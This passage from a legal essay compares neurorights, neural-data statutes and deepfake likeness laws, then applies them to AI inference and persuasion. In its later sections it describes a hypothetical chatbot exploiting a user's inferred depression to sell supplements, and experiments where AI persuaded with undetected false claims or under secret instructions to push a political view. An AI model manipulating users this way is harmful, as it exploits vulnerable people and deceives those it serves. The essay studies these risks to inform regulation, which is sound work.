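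It is less clear why the right belongs in copyright law. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, called the Danish plan and a similar Dutch one the "right idea, wrong legal framework". A written question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) raised his point with the minister in October 2025. Copyright helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas this law is meant to stop sharing. The Digital Services Act does not require a copyright, since a prohibition in any Danish statute would make an imitation illegal content. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) presents the proposal as a way to strengthen the legal basis for reporting, but a personality right would have done that too.

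The choice between a copyright-like right and a personality right matters because people can sign copyright-like rights away. A young singer who licenses her digital voice to a label for decades may have less control over it than she had under an older personality right that she could not transfer. Legislators have tended to restrict transfers of brain data instead. Delaware restricts the sale of sensitive data even with consent, and an Argentine bill would forbid the sale of neurodata.

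### Chile's right to digital integrity

Chile's deepfake bill, Boletín 17.795-19, entered the Chamber of Deputies on 21 August 2025. Diez Ringele (2026), in *Deepfakes, inteligencia artificial generativa y derecho a la integridad digital*, reproduces and criticises its original text. Under article 4, every person has the exclusive right to authorise the digital reproduction of their image, body or voice by AI, and unauthorised use infringes their "digital integrity". The bill's other provisions turn this into specific duties:

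- Nobody may generate, distribute or store a realistic imitation without the person's prior, informed and verifiable consent, which the person can withdraw at any time.
- Satire, criticism and information are exempt only if the content is manifestly unreal and causes neither misinformation nor serious harm.
- Heirs or representatives hold the right for 50 years after death.
- Platforms must remove unauthorised content within 72 hours of a notice from the person affected.
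- Breaches lead to fines of 100 to 1,000 monthly tax units, an inflation-linked unit worth about 70,000 pesos, and to compensation for financial and moral damage. A court can order removal while a case is pending.

The ban on storing imitations goes well beyond the Danish bill, which concerns publication. It would cover a teenager who makes a realistic video of a friend and never shows it to anyone. The satire exemption is narrower than Denmark's, because good satire is often realistic. Diez Ringele expects cautious satirists to stay silent when they are unsure whether the exemption protects them. He also objects that the fines do not depend on the offender's wealth or profits. The largest would be about 70 million pesos, a negligible sum for a global platform, while fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

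The Chamber's science committee considered the bill first and approved it in general. Representatives of Chilean actors, songwriters and record producers spoke about the threat to artists, according to TVR, a Chilean channel. In July 2026, the whole Chamber approved the idea of a digital integrity bill, the latest reported step. Cooperativa gives no file number for that bill, but the right and the duties on platforms match those in Boletín 17.795-19. Deputies may still change the wording, and the Senate must also approve the bill.

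Diez Ringele traces the bill's legal basis to the constitutional guarantees of private life and honour and to court decisions protecting a person's image. He does not mention the 2021 neurorights amendment, although the bill uses similar vocabulary. For the idea of digital integrity, he cites Vardanyan and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that data protection safeguards data as market goods and that the law should protect the "digital subject" behind them. The idea also had a constitutional precedent in Europe. In June 2023 voters in Geneva added a right to digital integrity to the canton's constitution, covering protection against abusive data processing, online security and a life offline. A Chilean deputy may have invoked neurorights in debate, but the bill's original articles do not depend on them.

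Chile's neurorights amendment left definitions, duties and penalties for later, whereas its deepfake bill sets them out without amending the Constitution. If the bill passes, deepfake victims will be able to cite a deadline and a sum of money, which headset users in Chile still cannot do after five years of constitutional protection.

A third Chilean text is easy to confuse with this one because both concern AI. In November 2026 the Senate's committee on future challenges, science and technology unanimously approved the idea of a bill on AI systems, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. The bill is based on the EU's AI Act. It sorts systems into four risk levels, prohibits uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and allows fines of up to 20,000 tax units. The government's promised replacement text did not arrive in time for the vote, and the committee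 provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The bill regulates suppliers and users of AI and does not create the right to digital integrity. The 2024 version that Diez Ringele examined did not define deepfakes or impose a general duty to label them, though its bans might cover the worst sexual ones.

### A face is easier to define than a brain signal

Neural-data statutes have trouble defining neural data, as the muscle-sensing wristband showed. A person's likeness is easier to identify, because most people can tell whether a video shows a particular person, and a judge can compare it with a photograph. The word "realistic" in the Danish and Chilean texts excludes cartoons and crude impressions, and a judge can apply it without an expert.

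Rights over voices are less clear, because two people can sound alike. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded it in her own voice. Tennessee's definition of a voice requires the sound to be attributable to a particular individual, but listeners here might attribute it to Johansson even though an unknown actress recorded it. A strong right for Johansson could stop the other actress from selling her own voice.

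The harder disputes about deepfakes concern the exceptions. Danish and Chilean judges would have to decide when a joke becomes misinformation and how much harm is serious, and these questions affect political speech. An overly broad deepfake statute can silence comedians, whereas an overly broad neural-data statute makes companies collect some extra consent forms.

### Who can act, and what they can get

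| Measure | Protected thing | Who can act | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, likeness and voice | The person, heirs and, for artists, a record company | Court order, damages and profits | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Voice and visual likeness in digital replicas | The person depicted | Liability of makers and distributors | Approved by a Senate committee, June 2026 |
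| Danish bill | Realistic digital imitations of personal characteristics and performances | The person depicted | Removal by platforms, with fines if they ignore notices | Introduced October 2026 |
| Chilean bill | Realistic AI imitations of image, body or voice | The person, heirs or representatives | Removal, damages and fines | Approved in general by the Chamber, July 2026 |

All four measures let the person depicted start the process, whereas the state privacy statutes on neural data leave enforcement to public authorities. One practical reason is that an individual right to sue is more useful to people who know they have been harmed. Someone who finds a fake video of themselves can point to the harm, but a headset user seldom learns that a company has sold their recordings, so they need an investigator who can look inside the company.

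The two groups also have different allies. Actors' unions and record labels already earn money from faces and voices, and they want a right they can license and enforce. In Chile, the industry bodies at the committee hearings mostly asked for a new law, while in California, technology trade associations opposed the neural-data bill. This helps explain why the deepfake proposals resemble intellectual property and give so much to record companies and heirs.

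### Whether the new rights have won anything

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish and Chilean bills are not in force, so no one has won a case under them. Claimants have been able to use Tennessee's act since 2024, but two of the most informative American cases on cloned voices and faces arose under other states' laws.

One of them relied on the New York statute that followed Roberson's defeat. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo for selling AI voices that they said were clones of theirs. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims but let them proceed under New York's civil rights law, which the legislature had extended to voices in the 1990s. The judge did not decide whether Lovo had broken that law, but the ruling shows that a right created for printed posters can cover an AI voice if legislators have kept the list of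 protected things up to date.

In the other case, the rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued the blogger Milagro Cooper, who had directed her followers to a pornographic deepfake of the rapper. In December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Cooper liable for defamation, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and under a 2022 Florida statute on promoting altered sexual images. The two older claims rested largely on Cooper's other posts about the rapper. The new statute probably did make the difference for the deepfake, because Cooper had not made the video, and defamation and publicity law do not easily cover directing people to someone else's fake.

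The Florida statute succeeded by being narrow. It names a particular act rather than declaring a general right over one's face, and it lets the victim sue for at least $10,000 without proving a larger loss, much as the Illinois bills would for neural data. Tennessee's rule on cloning software is similarly specific. It is the part of the ELVIS Act most likely to produce a result that the 1984 statute could not, because that statute did not address toolmakers.

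## Whether creating new rights did more than extending old ones

So far, claimants have won almost nothing from new rights over the mind that older law could not have given them. Adding neural data to existing privacy statutes has changed more, at least on paper, and the Florida verdict over a pornographic deepfake suggests that a narrow prohibition with minimum damages can do even more. Critics of neurorights predicted that the new rights would add little, but they paid less attention to how much new drafting an old right may need before anyone can use it.

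### The case against new rights

In a 2022 article, Bublitz argues at length against the five rights that the Neurorights Foundation promotes, though he does not deny that the mind needs legal protection. According to *On Neurorights*, he argued in 2013 that the law should recognise cognitive liberty as a "basic human right". By 2022 he wanted the lobbying for the five rights to stop and lawyers to develop existing rights instead.

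Bublitz starts from the problem of rights inflation. Human rights have force because there are few of them and governments cannot easily set them aside. He quotes the philosopher James Griffin's observation that any group will be tempted to declare whatever it regards as most important to be a human right. If many groups succeed, human rights become rhetoric. He therefore argues that anyone proposing a new right must show that the existing ones fall short.

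This kind of inflation is hard to observe, and nobody has shown that Chileans' other rights became weaker after 2021. The closest evidence is the Emotiv judgment, in which the Supreme Court quoted the new constitutional text in full but did not decide whether the company had broken the data protection statute. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told Spichak he was concerned that the neurorights debate draws attention away from data protection and other fundamental rights. The judgment is consistent with his concern, though the judges might have passed over the statute even without the new text.

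Advocates of new rights often argue that existing rights are too old to protect against neurotechnology, which the drafters of the Universal Declaration could hardly have imagined in 1948. Bublitz agrees that the drafters could hardly have foreseen it, but argues that old rights can cover new cases because they are worded generally. *Selvi*, in which judges applied a 1950 constitution to an EEG test, supports his argument.

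He also objects that human rights restrict democratic choice. A right to mental augmentation, for example, could reshape job markets and schools, and a legislature that later regretted the effects could not easily reverse them. This objection is strong against new constitutional and treaty rights but weak against statutes, since legislators can change a statute by an ordinary vote, as Colorado's could with their definition of neural data. Chile's Congress would need a special majority to remove the 2021 paragraph, although it leaves Congress to decide most of its content.

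Bublitz then asks what makes brain data special compared with search histories, banking records or phone movement profiles. If brain data are one more kind of sensitive data, they can be added to the existing list and need no separate framework. If they are exceptional, someone has to explain why, and he suspects the explanations rely on exaggerated claims about mind reading. He guessed in 2022 that the technology would take another decade to cause widespread human rights concerns.

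Later evidence on mind reading supports Bublitz. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, reports best results of 78% and 83%. In those experiments, cooperative participants imagined content that the researchers had specified, over repeated trials, and a decoder chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%. The review concludes that the reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent. Bublitz's argument about timing is less convincing for recordings that companies are already storing.

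### The five rights against Alston's criteria

Bublitz judges the five rights by Philip Alston's 1984 criteria, which require a new right to be important, consistent with existing law without repeating it, backed by wide international consensus, and precise. He finds that none of the five passes.

The right to personal identity is too vague, because "identity" can mean being the same person over time, having a certain character or belonging to a group. The Foundation's early description referred to technology that disrupts "the sense of self" and blurs the line between consciousness and technological inputs. Bublitz wonders whether smartphones already do this, and whether people would have a right to connect their brains to a network or a duty not to. If the right concerns character or reputation, many legal systems already recognise it.

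The proposed right to free will is no more precise. It is meant to give people "ultimate control" over their decisions, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether anyone has that. Bublitz thinks developing a right against manipulation would be more useful, but it would need a theory of which influences are wrongful, not just another statement that nobody should manipulate people.

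Bublitz considers mental privacy the only one of the five neurorights precise enough to support a claim in a concrete case, but he rejects it because it repeats existing law. The 1890 article that launched the right to privacy in the United States already covered a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions", and Bublitz sees the privacy of the mind as one application of the general right, like the privacy of the bedroom. A separate right would not settle the hard question of when the state may intrude, for instance to investigate a crime.

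Fair access to mental augmentation fails mainly for lack of consensus, since people reasonably disagree about whether anyone should enhance a healthy mind. It is also unclear whether the right promises access or only equal access. Bublitz points out that if advocates just want international guidelines, three treaties already regulate drugs, the most common means of enhancement. The last right, protection from algorithmic bias, addresses a real problem but covers only biased software, not biased people, who may be worse. He would leave the problem to general legislation on AI.

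Ienca and Andorno had applied the same criteria to their own four rights in 2017 and concluded that all four met them. Their list is different, so both verdicts could be right, except on mental privacy, which is on both lists. The disagreement there is about whether the right repeats existing ones. Ienca and Andorno want to protect the brain signal as well as the information someone extracts from it. Alston's criterion does not specify how much a new right must add to avoid being a repetition. A practical test is whether it lets a claimant demand something they could not demand before.

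Bublitz does accept some additions to existing law. If the GDPR leaves out neural data that deserve protection, he suggests, the EU could add them to article 9 next to genetic data. Most of the US states that have legislated made much the same change to their own lists of protected data. His criticism therefore applies strongly to Chile's method but hardly at all to Colorado's.

### The case for new rights

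Supporters reply that general rights leave too much open. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann (2021), in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, call existing guarantees such as dignity, liberty and privacy "very generic terms, often subject to interpretation". Their main example is article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy. They write that the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on it mentions neither technology nor the privacy of thoughts. They are wrong about technology, because the 1988 comment calls for legal rules on personal information held on computers and data banks by public or private bodies. But the comment does not mention thoughts, so no official text would contradict a government that read article 17 narrowly.

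*International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, the Foundation's 2022 review of seven human rights treaties by Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, finds that the treaties protect agency best and identity worst. By the advocates' own account, then, the largest gap is in the area where Bublitz found the proposed right too vague to use. The review also finds that detailed treaty provisions adapt badly to neurotechnology, while broad ones, especially in older treaties, are easier to extend through interpretation. This is close to Bublitz's view of how human rights law works. A detailed new treaty on the brain would presumably adapt just as badly to later technologies.

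The problems with consent are a better argument for change. Yuste told Spichak that neurotechnology companies' user agreements are "predatory" and that "the company is taking everything". Where general privacy law treats consent as sufficient, a customer can lose its protection by clicking "I agree". The Santiago Court of Appeals reasoned this way when it dismissed Girardi's claim. But a customer could sign away a new right to mental privacy just as easily. The law also has to specify what counts as consent, as Vermont's privacy statute does by excluding acceptance of general terms, or forbid some uses even with consent.

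Andorno has made the most careful argument for giving courts and legislators a specific starting point. In *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework* (2024), written for the Council of Europe, he accepts that the general right to privacy already covers neural data, because the European Court of Human Rights interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. But in *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), the Court refused to use that method to derive a right that the Convention had not originally included. This limit matters less here, because the drafters deliberately left out divorce, the subject of *Johnston*, but not the brain.

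Andorno also argues that specific norms are clearer and more consistent than court rulings, which may take years and usually settle individual cases. *Selvi* did take about six years, but Chile's implementing bill has now been in Congress for about as long and is still not law. Legislation has not been consistent in the United States, where the first five states to act wrote four definitions of neural data. Specific norms can still be worth having, but the advantages Andorno describes come from detailed rules, most of which he expects national civil and criminal law to supply. He also recommends a right to mental privacy, to make clear that the law protects the self from intrusion and not just a category of data.

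Nita Farahany, the Duke legal scholar, wants a wider right. She told Spichak that cognitive liberty would include self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy, and could protect people against technologies that predict their mental states without measuring the brain. Writers define cognitive liberty differently, though. Some include a right to enhance one's mind, while Andorno accepts only a right to refuse, partly because the wider version might oblige the state to provide devices to anyone who wanted them. Farahany also proposes, more concretely, that companies should keep this kind of data on the device that collects it. Engineers can follow that rule, and inspectors can check it, without having to define cognitive liberty.

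### Positions in between

Ienca has become more cautious since 2017. In *On Neurorights* he treats neurorights by default as interpretations of existing rights, which must pass further tests to count as new. He takes some of these tests from the philosopher James Nickel, who asks whether a right responds to a common and serious threat, whether its burdens are no larger than necessary, and whether most countries could put it into practice. Under Nickel's tests, side effects count against a proposal, which is not directly the case under Alston's criteria. Ienca told Spichak that he was agnostic about whether to create rights or reinterpret them.

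Andorno calls the dispute over whether to create new rights or extend old ones largely theoretical. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* similarly observes that the proposals differ on method but generally agree on the interests to protect. However, the method matters a good deal to someone with a complaint, because it determines whom they can sue, in which court and for what.

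Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, reject a right to mental privacy but favour rules for particular settings. They use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. When a new technology changes one of these, the test is whether the change harms the purpose of the setting. If a doctor's office starts collecting patients' histories through an app that stores them with outside companies, patients may tell their doctors less and get worse treatment. By the same reasoning, a meditation headband may send recordings to its maker to produce a chart, but selling them to an insurer does nothing for the wearer, even if the terms of use allow it.

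They answer each of the usual reasons for treating brain data as special. Behavioural data can be just as revealing. Leaked documents indicated that Facebook had developed tools to infer when teenagers felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed". Much of what people do online is habitual, so they control it no better than their brain signals. People can also do without a headset more easily than without a phone. Nobody can predict what a company will infer from any kind of data once it has combined that data with other data. This seems right for current consumer devices.

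Two parts of their case are weaker. They compare brain data with genetic data to show that the problem is familiar, but legislators responded to genetic data with an international declaration, a category in the GDPR and special statutes in American states. The comparison is therefore a reason to give brain data its own entry in the law. They also list HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, among the frameworks that already apply. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but it generally does not cover a company that sells brain-sensing headbands directly to the public, and Colorado's legislators acted because of that gap.

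More recent work is still divided along these lines. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, an article from September 2026, the dominant view in the literature is that established rights already cover most foreseeable situations for individuals. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) accepts that a neural category covers a technically recognisable area, but argues that the source of a signal cannot by itself determine whether mental privacy is at stake. Even someone who filed an amicus brief (a submission by an outsider to the case) in the Emotiv litigation argues, in Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, that laws on brain data are only first steps and that freedom of thought, an old right, needs strengthening.

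### The cases side by side

The table compares measures already adopted, and leaves out bills. "Older law" means whatever applied before the measure.

| Measure | Legal form | Gap it filled | Precision of the duty | Enforcer | Use so far | Side effects | Same result under older law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment | New constitutional text | Perhaps recordings that identify nobody | Low | Courts, when someone sues | One judgment, 2023 | Confusion over the health agency's role; Emotiv stopped sales | Yes for deletion, probably for the product review |
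| US state privacy statutes | New category in existing laws | Brain recordings unrelated to health | High for headsets, low for wristbands | Mostly attorneys general | No reported enforcement | Disputes over definitions | No, where the state requires consent |
| Vermont's Act 101 | Declaration of rights in a statute | None yet | Low | None named | None | None known | Yes |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Soft law | None that a person can enforce | Mixed | None | Guidance for states | None known | Yes |
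| *Selvi*, India | Old constitutional rights, extended | Forced brain tests | High | Courts | Repeated, up to 2026 | Police seek consent instead | It is older law |
| GDPR, EU | General data law, applied | Most recordings linked to a person | Medium | Data protection authorities and courts | Fine over emotion software, 2022 | Reason to avoid health claims | It is older law |
| AI Act bans, EU | New prohibitions, no individual right | Emotion inference at work and in education | High, with disputed edges | National authorities | Fines possible since August 2025 | May block some useful software | Partly, through the GDPR |
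| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Additions to an existing statute | Voices; makers of cloning software | High | The person, heirs, record companies | Claims possible since July 2024 | Risk for people who sound alike | Not against software makers |
| Florida's 2022 statute | New prohibition with a right to sue | Promoting altered sexual images | High | The person depicted | Jury verdict, 2025 | None known | Probably not |

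This is a small and uneven sample. Indian courts have had sixteen years to apply *Selvi*, while most of the US statutes on neural data are less than two years old or not yet in force. A statute with no cases may have failed, or companies may be obeying it, and outsiders cannot tell which. The last column mostly compares the texts of laws, because courts do not decide the same dispute twice under different laws. The only judgment on a neuroright is also disputed. According to Spichak, the Chilean law professors Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras argued that the amendment was irrelevant to the Emotiv case because existing data protection law already accounted for the deletion.

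With those reservations, comparing the laws' legal form and precision favours modest measures. The duties are vaguest in Chile's amendment and Vermont's declaration, the two texts that come closest to proclaiming new rights. Drafters who want wide agreement choose general words, sometimes deliberately. *What a NeuroRights legislation should not look like* criticises the Latin American Parliament's model law on neurorights because its drafters kept it broad so that later reforms could be "permanently incorporated". A broad principle is harmless if somebody supplies the detailed rules, but constitutions already contained broad principles on privacy and integrity. Chile lacked detailed rules before its amendment and still lacks them.

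New legal texts filled small, specific gaps, such as the sale of gamers' brain recordings in Colorado and the promotion of deepfakes made by someone else in Florida. Nobody has yet won a case about a lost sense of self or impaired free will, which were among the threats raised in the campaign for neurorights. Better devices may cause such harms, but a court would first have to decide what "sense of self" and "free will" mean.

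None of the neural data measures created a new authority to enforce them. The US statutes relied on officials who already had other work, and Chile's amendment relied on people willing to sue. Liz Throssell, a spokesperson for the UN Human Rights Office, told Spichak that amending human rights takes a lot of time and that the priority should be to apply existing standards. But courts do not always apply existing standards. In India, the Patna High Court disregarded *Selvi* in 2023.

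Creating new rights and extending old ones have both had side effects. Gálvez told Spichak of concerns that Chile's provision had altered the functions of the health authorities and confused the law, and the exchange between the Supreme Court and the Institute of Public Health supports those concerns. Ruiz and colleagues' fear that neurorights will stop medical research is still a prediction, because it mainly concerns a bill that Congress has not passed. The GDPR and *Selvi* are examples of side effects from extending old law.

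### Right, definition, regulator and remedy

Vermont's two acts show what a definition adds to a declared right. Act 101 does not clearly require a company to ask before selling a headset user's recordings, but the privacy statute will make it unlawful to sell them without asking.

A definition does little if nobody discovers the sale, so the law also needs a regulator that can inspect companies, like the Hungarian authority that fined Budapest Bank. If the regulator does nothing, the user needs a remedy that does not require proving the full loss, such as the minimum damages in Florida's statute and the Illinois bills. In India, the equivalent remedy is excluding test results from trials, which removes part of the reason for testing.

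By this measure, most of the practical gains came from definitions, regulators and remedies. Legislators can add all three without declaring a new fundamental right. An old right can also work without a new definition if the regulator is active, as in Hungary.

A constitutional right binds public bodies, which Vermont's privacy statute exempts, and is harder for a later government to repeal than a statute. In India, however, existing constitutional guarantees were enough to restrain the police. A new right would add most in a country whose constitution has no comparable guarantee or whose judges read the existing ones narrowly.

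The advocates of new rights can also claim that their campaign helped to extend an existing law. Spichak reports that the Neurorights Foundation worked with the Colorado Medical Society to sponsor the 2024 bill that added neural data to Colorado's privacy act. Bublitz had advised two years earlier that lobbying for the five neurorights should stop. The Colorado law contains none of them and resembles his own suggestion for the GDPR. Susser and Cabrera fear that a separate campaign for the brain divides the wider privacy movement, but in Colorado it helped to strengthen a general privacy statute. Nobody can know whether legislators would have acted as readily on a plain request for better data protection.

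## What the cases imply for AI inference, persuasion and automated decisions

Most neurorights laws protect recordings of the nervous system, but AI can affect a person's mind or prospects without using such recordings. Software can infer an illness from someone's messages, persuade people to change their opinions, or decide who gets a loan. Scholars and advocates have proposed new rights against all three, and older law already covers part of each.

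### Illness inferred from messages

Suppose a company runs a free chatbot for everyday advice. One user writes late at night that she can't sleep, has stopped seeing friends and doesn't see the point of much. The company's software estimates from her messages that she has an 80% chance of being depressed. The chatbot then recommends a "mood supplement" for €40 a month, at the hour when she usually sounds worst.

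EU law already covers most of this. Her messages and the estimate are both personal data, and because the estimate concerns her health, the company would in practice need her explicit consent under article 9 of the GDPR. That holds even if the estimate is only a guess, because the Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority that article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. So this user is better protected than the player of the brain-sensing game, whose attention profile fell outside article 9.

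Consumer law covers the sales pitch. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, courts judging whether a trader behaved aggressively consider whether it knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The company's own estimate would be evidence that it knew of the misfortune. Since 2022, customers have been entitled to individual remedies, such as compensation or ending the contract.

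Rights aimed at the brain do much worse, as the table shows. The table includes the "right to reasonable inferences" that the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019.

| Rule or proposal | Covers the estimate? | Covers the sales pitch? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, as health data | Yes, as a use of health data |
| EU consumer law | No | Yes, if the company knowingly exploited her condition |
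| Vermont's privacy statute, from 2028 | Yes, as consumer health data | Yes, unless she consented |
| US entries for neural data | No | No |
| Chile's amendment | Only on a very literal reading | Only on a very literal reading |
| Ienca and Andorno's four rights | Probably not | Probably not |
| Farahany's cognitive liberty | Yes | Probably |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Yes | Yes, as the purpose of the inference |

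The European Group on Ethics distinguishes neuro-AI from conventional digital systems because, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism, neuro-AI can potentially infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user and personalise its influence. The chatbot in the example does all three with text.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would add to current law. A company that wanted to draw a high-risk inference about someone would have to show in advance that the data were an acceptable basis for it, that the inference was relevant to the company's purpose, and that the method was accurate. The person could then challenge the result. Under article 9, the person's consent can be enough to allow the processing even if the software has no predictive value. But an ordinary statute could impose these duties, and a regulator would still have to interpret "reasonable".

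The harder problem is that the company may never estimate depression. It could train software to predict which users will buy a supplement at two in the morning, and the software would probably pick out many of the same people as a depression estimate. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) raises a similar doubt about a company that uses a postcode, which isn't sensitive data, as a stand-in for race. A user would have to show that the prediction revealed her health even though no one at the company had treated it as health information.

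For AI inference, the evidence favours adding to existing statutes. A legislature could list mental states such as distress and loneliness as sensitive, and forbid companies from using signs of ill health to sell things. But a later legislature can loosen a statute as easily as an earlier one tightened it, and the EU is considering such changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU data law. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, objects that the text presumes companies have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a negotiating note from June, lists a new exception for sensitive data in the development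 of AI systems. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, expects the original proposal to weaken protection for inferred as well as explicit sensitive data.

Noyb exaggerates when it says the result is almost no limits. People could still object, and a legitimate interest doesn't satisfy article 9, so the chatbot company would still need explicit consent to sell on the basis of the estimate. It could more easily train the software on users' messages, though. None of this is law yet, since the Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A constitutional right would be harder to loosen, but the EU already has one. Article 8 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the Court of Justice can annul legislation that violates it.

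### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted about it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Hours of coaching with the same AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

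In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

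Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot pushing an opinion during ordinary use. For four weeks before the experiment, 3,160 registered voters from three US states used a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

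The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, the covert messages would have shifted the vote by about 1 point, an estimate too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21 points. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who received more of the messages weren't more persuaded.

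The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Some features of the study, such as paying people to have ten conversations a week, probably made the covert persuasion more effective. Others may have made it less effective, since the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and training a model to persuade can make it more persuasive.

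### What a right against manipulation would have to define

The experiments bear out Bublitz's warning that a right against manipulation needs a theory of wrongful influence, because the obvious tests give strange results.

One test for prohibiting AI persuasion is how strongly it influences people. That test would rule out both the AI that raised money for Save the Children and AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average, more than their own open conversation did.

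Secrecy seems a better test, since people can't resist an influence they don't know about, but it would cover the assistant that shifted the vote by about 1 point and not the conversation that shifted it by 21. Requiring disclosure that the persuader is an AI might not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers haven't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

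Lawmakers could instead regulate messages tailored to a person's psychological profile. The evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive with a 2025 study that found only small effects.

Falsehood is easier to define, and a rule against it would help audiences, who have been found unable to filter out false claims. The rule would have to bind the company that trains and deploys the model. But a general ban on false political claims would conflict with free-speech protections, as California's law on election deepfakes did.

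Consumer law avoids most of these problems by focusing on purchases. The EU directive lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure illnesses. For anything not on the list, courts ask whether a misleading or aggressive practice was likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Judges can apply this test without a theory of free will. It suits the chatbot that sells supplements, and it allows ordinary advertising, which persuades openly.

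It doesn't help against a company that has its chatbot favour basic income, because the company isn't selling anything. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems wouldn't help much either, since it requires significant harm, and slightly changing someone's opinion about a policy hardly counts. Yet, as Velez and colleagues point out, effects of this size could matter in a close election. An individual right would fill this gap badly, because most users would never learn that their assistant had secret instructions, and a court would struggle to identify anyone harmed by them.

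Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits. Covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's output, so an outsider can send it the same questions over time and look for changes. A statute could require companies to allow these audits and to publish any instruction to favour a political position. The strongest objection is that an authority with power over the findings would be supervising political speech. A government could use that power to punish companies for chatbot answers it dislikes. Legislators could reduce that danger by having researchers do the audits and limiting the authority to enforcing the access and publication requirements.

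### Automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

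An earlier version of the right, in a 1995 directive, had hardly any effect, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). The word "solely" threatened to make the new version just as ineffective. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the right for covering very few decisions, because most involve a human at some point.

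The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, narrowed that loophole. A German woman, whom the court calls OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA reported negatively on her. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

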